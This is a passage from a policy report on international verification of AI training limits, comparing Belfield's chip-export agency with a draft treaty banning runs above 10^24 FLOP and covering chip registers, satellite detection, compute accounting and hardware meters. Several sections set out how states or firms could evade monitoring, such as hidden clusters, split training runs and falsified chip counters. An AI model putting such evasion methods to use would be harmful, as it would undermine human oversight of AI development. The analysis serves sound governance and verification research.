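The companies can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. They have some reason not to, because customers, insurers and governments would notice, and because the UK institute's findings help them fix weaknesses before criminals find them. These incentives are strongest for ordinary bugs and weakest when an evaluator wants to delay a product that is worth billions or about to overtake a rival's, which is when the public most needs an independent opinion.

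A legal right of access would remove most of this dependence, and the EU has shown that a legislature can create one. The United States could do so in stages, first requiring companies to notify CAISI of very large training runs and later giving CAISI the right to test the resulting models. Without more staff, however, CAISI would build up a backlog of notifications, like BIS's backlog of open checks. Embedded evaluators could cover part of the gap while CAISI hires, provided they send it their full findings and not a summary the company has edited.

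## Proposals for international inspection and limits on training

A government's right to inspect AI developers applies only within its own borders. If it slows its own companies, it cannot tell whether a rival country is doing the same, and people often cite this uncertainty as a reason not to slow down at all. Researchers have therefore proposed agreements under which inspectors would check chips and training runs in several countries.

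Two detailed proposals differ on whether large training runs should continue. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants them to continue under common standards. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want them to stop, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, and fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction.

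### An agency backed by chip exports

Belfield describes four institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an International AI Agency, a Secure Chips Agreement, and a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models. The agency would set safety and security standards, check that members follow them and help members share the benefits of AI. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, chip-producing countries would export large quantities of the best chips only to states that meet the agency's standards. This agreement is modeled on the NPT, whose members may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards.

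The first members would probably be the United States and its allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control most of the chip supply chain. Belfield expects China to stay outside because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage.

Each member would regulate its own developers. A company planning a training run above a threshold, initially 10^26 FLOP, would notify its government, assess the risks, protect the model weights and let outsiders test the model. Governments might later require approval before training starts. The threshold would rise over time so that the rules kept covering only a few companies.

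The agency would begin by comparing companies' published policies with their conduct, then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors to the largest clusters. The inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. Belfield defends this slow pace by pointing out that the IAEA got its model inspection agreement about thirteen years after its founding.

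A state that broke the rules would lose access to new chips until it complied. This would be a serious penalty for a country that wants to compete at the frontier of AI, because a stockpile of chips goes out of date within a few years.

Access to chips is also the main incentive to join, but events since 2024 have weakened that incentive. The UAE obtained chips in return for investment, military support and largely unpublished promises, and BIS has licensed H200s for China. A government that can get chips through a bilateral deal has little reason to accept international inspectors. Belfield also planned to build on an American executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Ansari notes.

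Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and might seem unfair to countries that import chips. It could also antagonise China, though he replies that it would at least offer Beijing a way to get chips that the existing controls denied it. That argument has been weaker since the US began selling H200s to China without international inspection.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter arrangement in which an international body would certify countries, much as aviation authorities do, and national regulators would oversee individual firms. This would require fewer inspectors but would depend on the regulators' independence. The chairman of the Abu Dhabi firm G42 is also the UAE's national security adviser, so certifying the country would prove little about how well the firm was supervised.

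### A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues have written a full draft treaty with these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Other training | above 10^22 FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Owning connected AI chips | above 16 H100-equivalents | only in a declared, monitored site |

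Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run, used about 500 times as much compute as the draft ban allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a limit on training compute. These limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so even researchers who favour a ban differ by a factor of 1,000 on where to set it.

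The treaty would be open to all states, but the United States and China would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would appoint the head of a technical body and could veto that body's decisions. The council could act only if both countries agreed. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does with the IAEA.

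Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and either move it to a declared site or place the existing site under monitoring. Each member would also give the technical body a register of the chips' types, quantities, locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval and 14 days' notice. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction, a safeguard that the AI Diffusion Rule lacked.

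Before a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code, data and planned compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

A member could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. A veto would at least be a warning, and both powers would keep using their own satellites and spies. But the veto is a considerable weakness, because these two countries have most of the world's chips.

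Enforcement would start with sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these failed, a member could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Such threats might deter a small country, but they would be extremely dangerous between two nuclear powers and could cause the kind of war the agreement is meant to help prevent.

States would join partly because only members could own large clusters or buy AI chips. Members would also gain some assurance that nobody else was secretly building superintelligence. That assurance is the main benefit for the United States, but only leaders who share the fear of extinction would think it worth giving up the US lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

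A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its clusters, and it might refuse. If the owner of a site as large as Colossus 2 expelled the inspectors and ran every chip at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 minutes and match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about ten days. Destroying the world's AI chips would lengthen this warning time to perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues reject that option because they want people to keep using existing AI, and rely instead on close monitoring and a credible response.

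### Finding and registering the chips

Inspectors would start with a register of who owns each chip and where it is. New chips are easier to register because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC does nearly all the advanced manufacturing and packaging, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could record each chip and follow it to a data centre. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register.

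Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips. If a company had diverted 1% of its chips, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspectors would have to switch the chips on to rule out dummies like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

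Satellites can help to find undeclared sites, mainly by their cooling equipment:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | large cooling towers or chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

One image-recognition program found all the data centres above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. They warn that this figure rests on a single study, and that a determined state might hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

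The smallest sites that satellites can reliably find are about 600 times larger than the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues expect police, sales records and whistleblowers to reveal the smaller clusters. These methods could work against a company hiding chips from its government, but a government hiding its own chips would control the police and could threaten whistleblowers. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum abroad, but this helps only those who can leave the country.

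### Checking what the chips compute

At a declared site, inspectors would compare the chips with the register, seal the equipment and install cameras. Then they would have to distinguish training from permitted work such as answering users' questions.

Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so their communication is a good clue to which of the two they are doing. Inspectors could replace the fast cables between servers with slow ones, leaving the chips suitable for inference but not for large training runs. This is one of the most practical ideas in the draft, because an inspector can check a cable without reading anyone's data.

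Software can also recognise training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in a cooperative setting, but no systematic tests against operators who disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, 10 of them secret training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of the secret runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would catch 9 or 10 of the secret runs and raise about 50 false alarms.

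*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a network device that could preserve evidence for later by capturing the data entering and leaving a cluster. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. If an operator later hands over altered records, their fingerprints will not match the ones made at the time. The device is only a schematic design so far, and it cannot detect chips at undeclared sites.

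With trustworthy records, inspectors can check a training run by repeating part of it:

1. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints, along with the code and data used between them.
2. The developer commits to these records by giving the inspectors their fingerprints during the run.
3. The inspectors choose some intervals at random after the run.
4. They load the checkpoint from the start of an interval, repeat the training with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

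Suppose a training run of 10^24 FLOP is divided into 1,000 intervals, and the developer used banned data in 50 of them but declared harmless data instead. If inspectors rerun 60 intervals chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of checking at least one of the falsely declared ones. This takes 6% of the original compute, or about 42 hours on 1,000 H100s. Computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so inspectors have to accept small differences in the results, and a skilled cheater could try to hide changes within that margin.

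Repeating a declared run cannot reveal a second, undeclared run on the same chips. For that, inspectors need to account for the cluster's total computation, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium:

unexplained computation = total computation − declared computation

At peak speed, 10,000 H100s could do 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors misjudge utilisation by two percentage points, the error is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the 10^24 FLOP that the treaty would ban. At a site the size of Colossus 2, 10^24 FLOP is less than 0.03% of what the chips could do in a month. Large enrichment plants have the same problem, since their measurement errors can exceed the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Accounting is therefore useful at small sites, but large sites also need physical limits such as slow cables.

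### Hardware that measures computation

A meter built into each chip could count operations more precisely. In one of three designs Ansari describes, thousands of small security circuits hold an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed case with the chip, where it monitors all the instructions and data. This design is easier to protect but might slow the chip down.

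The cheapest design uses counters that the H100 already has. Engineers built them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's basic software may be able to falsify their readings. The counters could help a regulator check a company that is cooperating, but they are not reliable enough to verify a treaty between rivals.

| Check | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | sales records and a few factories to watch | an international register |
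| Site inspection | methods from nuclear inspection | the right to enter |
| Power monitoring | meters that show large users | the rate of false alarms |
| Recognising training | software that works with honest operators | tests against dishonest ones |
| Recording network traffic | a schematic design | a device that both sides trust |
| Repeating part of a run | a basic method | a finished procedure that protects secrets |
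| Tamper-resistant meters | designs on paper | a working prototype |

Ansari found that the tools treaties need most are the least mature. He cites a 2024 estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, then another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in January 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Scher and colleagues think technicians could upgrade existing chips within one or two years once the technology is ready, provided a register already shows where the chips are.

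Until then, inspectors would need constant access to the machines. They could also switch off any chips they cannot check, which is reliable but expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback sufficient for declared sites. Their analysis is purely technical, though, and a government might not tolerate foreign inspectors shutting down a data centre that its hospitals use.

### How long a threshold lasts

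A fixed limit weakens as better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs. The time it lasts depends on the margin, meaning how many times more compute a dangerous capability needs than the limit allows:

years = ln(margin) / ln(yearly fall in compute needs)

If a dangerous capability now takes 10^26 FLOP and the limit is 10^24, the margin is 100.

| Margin | Needs fall 3-fold a year | Needs fall 6-fold a year |
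|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which is based on past progress in language models. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold by itself. Another invention with the same effect would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4.

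The treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, and for longer if the council agreed, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller sites. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, one that takes 100,000 H100s for 90 days today would take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four, when satellites would probably miss the site.

Belfield's threshold would rise while this one would have to fall, because they serve different purposes. Raising a threshold keeps regulators focused on the newest and largest models but gradually releases older levels of capability from control. Lowering it is meant to keep a dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, but requires checking more and more people.

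The draft treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI cheaper to train or AI chips more efficient. Medical tools, self-driving cars and other specialised applications would remain legal. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that probably hundreds of them matter most to frontier development.

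That group is small enough to watch, but a new algorithm can come from someone outside it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests reviewing declared training runs for unfamiliar methods. This could catch a state that develops a method in secret and then uses it on a large monitored cluster, but not one that also does the training at hidden sites. The research ban is therefore the hardest part of the treaty to check, and it would restrict scientists' freedom the most. Scher and colleagues dislike it but consider it necessary, because a compute limit alone would eventually require governments to monitor home computers.

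### Ways around a limit on training

A state or company could spread training over many small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, each just within the draft's limit, would have about 1,000 chips in total and cost about $32 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. They could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if they worked as efficiently as a single large cluster, or in about ten months at a tenth of that efficiency.

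The draft treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, and bans research into training methods that would escape monitoring. These rules would make it illegal to evade the limits by spreading training across several sites, but would not make such training easy to detect. Members would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. A compulsory register of every AI chip would be a stronger defence, but Scher and colleagues leave it out because they expect few chips to remain unaccounted for once members have declared their clusters.

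Another way around the limit is to use more computation after training. Some models become more capable when they work longer on each question, and a training limit does not count that computation. Scher and colleagues admit that this could weaken their proposal, but they accepted the risk because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. This assumption has since become riskier, because the draft would let a model like GPT-6 Astra keep running despite its "Critical" cyber rating. An agreement signed now would probably need rules for what the most capable existing models may do, and checking those rules would mean looking much more closely at users' work.

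Nobody can recall model weights once a developer has released them. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them public. The draft treaty lets people keep using these models but limits further training to 10^23 FLOP. This limit is hard to enforce because an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s can do that much training in about 73 days, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation. The treaty could prevent much larger modifications, which may be the best anyone can do about weights already on thousands of computers.

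### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Critics have made three main objections to an IAEA for AI: governments do not agree on the danger, software is intangible, and the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield answers that model tests will provide evidence about the danger, that training needs huge physical sites, and that the IAEA is a success by most assessments.

The argument that inspectors can monitor physical sites is convincing for training but not for finished models. Uranium enrichment and AI training both use expensive facilities to turn a scarce input into a dual-use product. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one, with one to three companies at many stages, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. Chips also become obsolete faster than centrifuges, so cutting off supplies has an effect sooner.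 But a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it could with stolen uranium.

Inspectors of AI training also have less physical evidence than nuclear inspectors. Making weapons-grade uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify months later, but a chip looks the same after a banned training run as after ordinary use. The IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb has been useful for decades, while a FLOP limit may need changing every year.

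Belfield's answer about agreement on the danger looks weaker than it did in 2024. Tests have produced more evidence, particularly on cyberattacks, but governments have drawn different conclusions from it.

The IAEA's record supports arguments both for and against a similar agency for AI. The IAEA is good at finding discrepancies where it has access, but it missed Iraq's secret programme, and its findings on Iran did not produce a lasting settlement. An AI agency could be equally competent and still have no effective response when a powerful member refuses to comply.

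The political bargain would also differ from that of the NPT, which allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons and subjects mainly the others to inspection. A limit on frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China first. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two countries allowed each other to watch former missile factories for 13 years, and START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Rivals can therefore accept intrusive checks. But the United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, and computations are much harder to count than missiles.

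### What governments have agreed so far

At their Washington summit in September 2026, US President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the governments gave no starting date for the incident channel. They also did not specify what counts as an incident or what information they would share.

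A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other. Scher and colleagues list such a hotline among the steps governments could take immediately. It requires no limits on training, which Trump ruled out after the summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and did not want to open its AI work to China.

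The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, quoting Xi as calling for cooperation on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

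A promise about military decisions is valuable but very hard to verify. The same computer could recommend a target to an officer or select one without approval, and an outside inspector would see little difference. The promise also does not limit how much computing power either army may use.

The talks are closely tied to the dispute over chips, as their timing shows. The American rule on rented computing power, which China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to, took effect on the day of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that large disagreements over chips and export controls remained. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

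Wider agreements face open American opposition. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, though he acknowledged that the technology needs careful handling (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). China has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi said in 2025 that it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Beijing's support for a rule-setting body does not show that it would let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

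In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel assesses research and has no power to enter a data centre or demand a company's records. It could still help by comparing verification methods and giving smaller countries an assessment that comes from neither the US nor the Chinese government.

Employees of AI companies also discussed tools to pace AI development in a July 2026 letter. Governments could test some of these tools before they agree on any limit. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries share the locations of their large data centres and pay for trial inspections that use satellite images and public records. The United States and China would reveal little by exchanging such lists, because satellites can already see the largest sites. Each could compare the other's list with its own images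 to judge how far it can trust the other's declarations.
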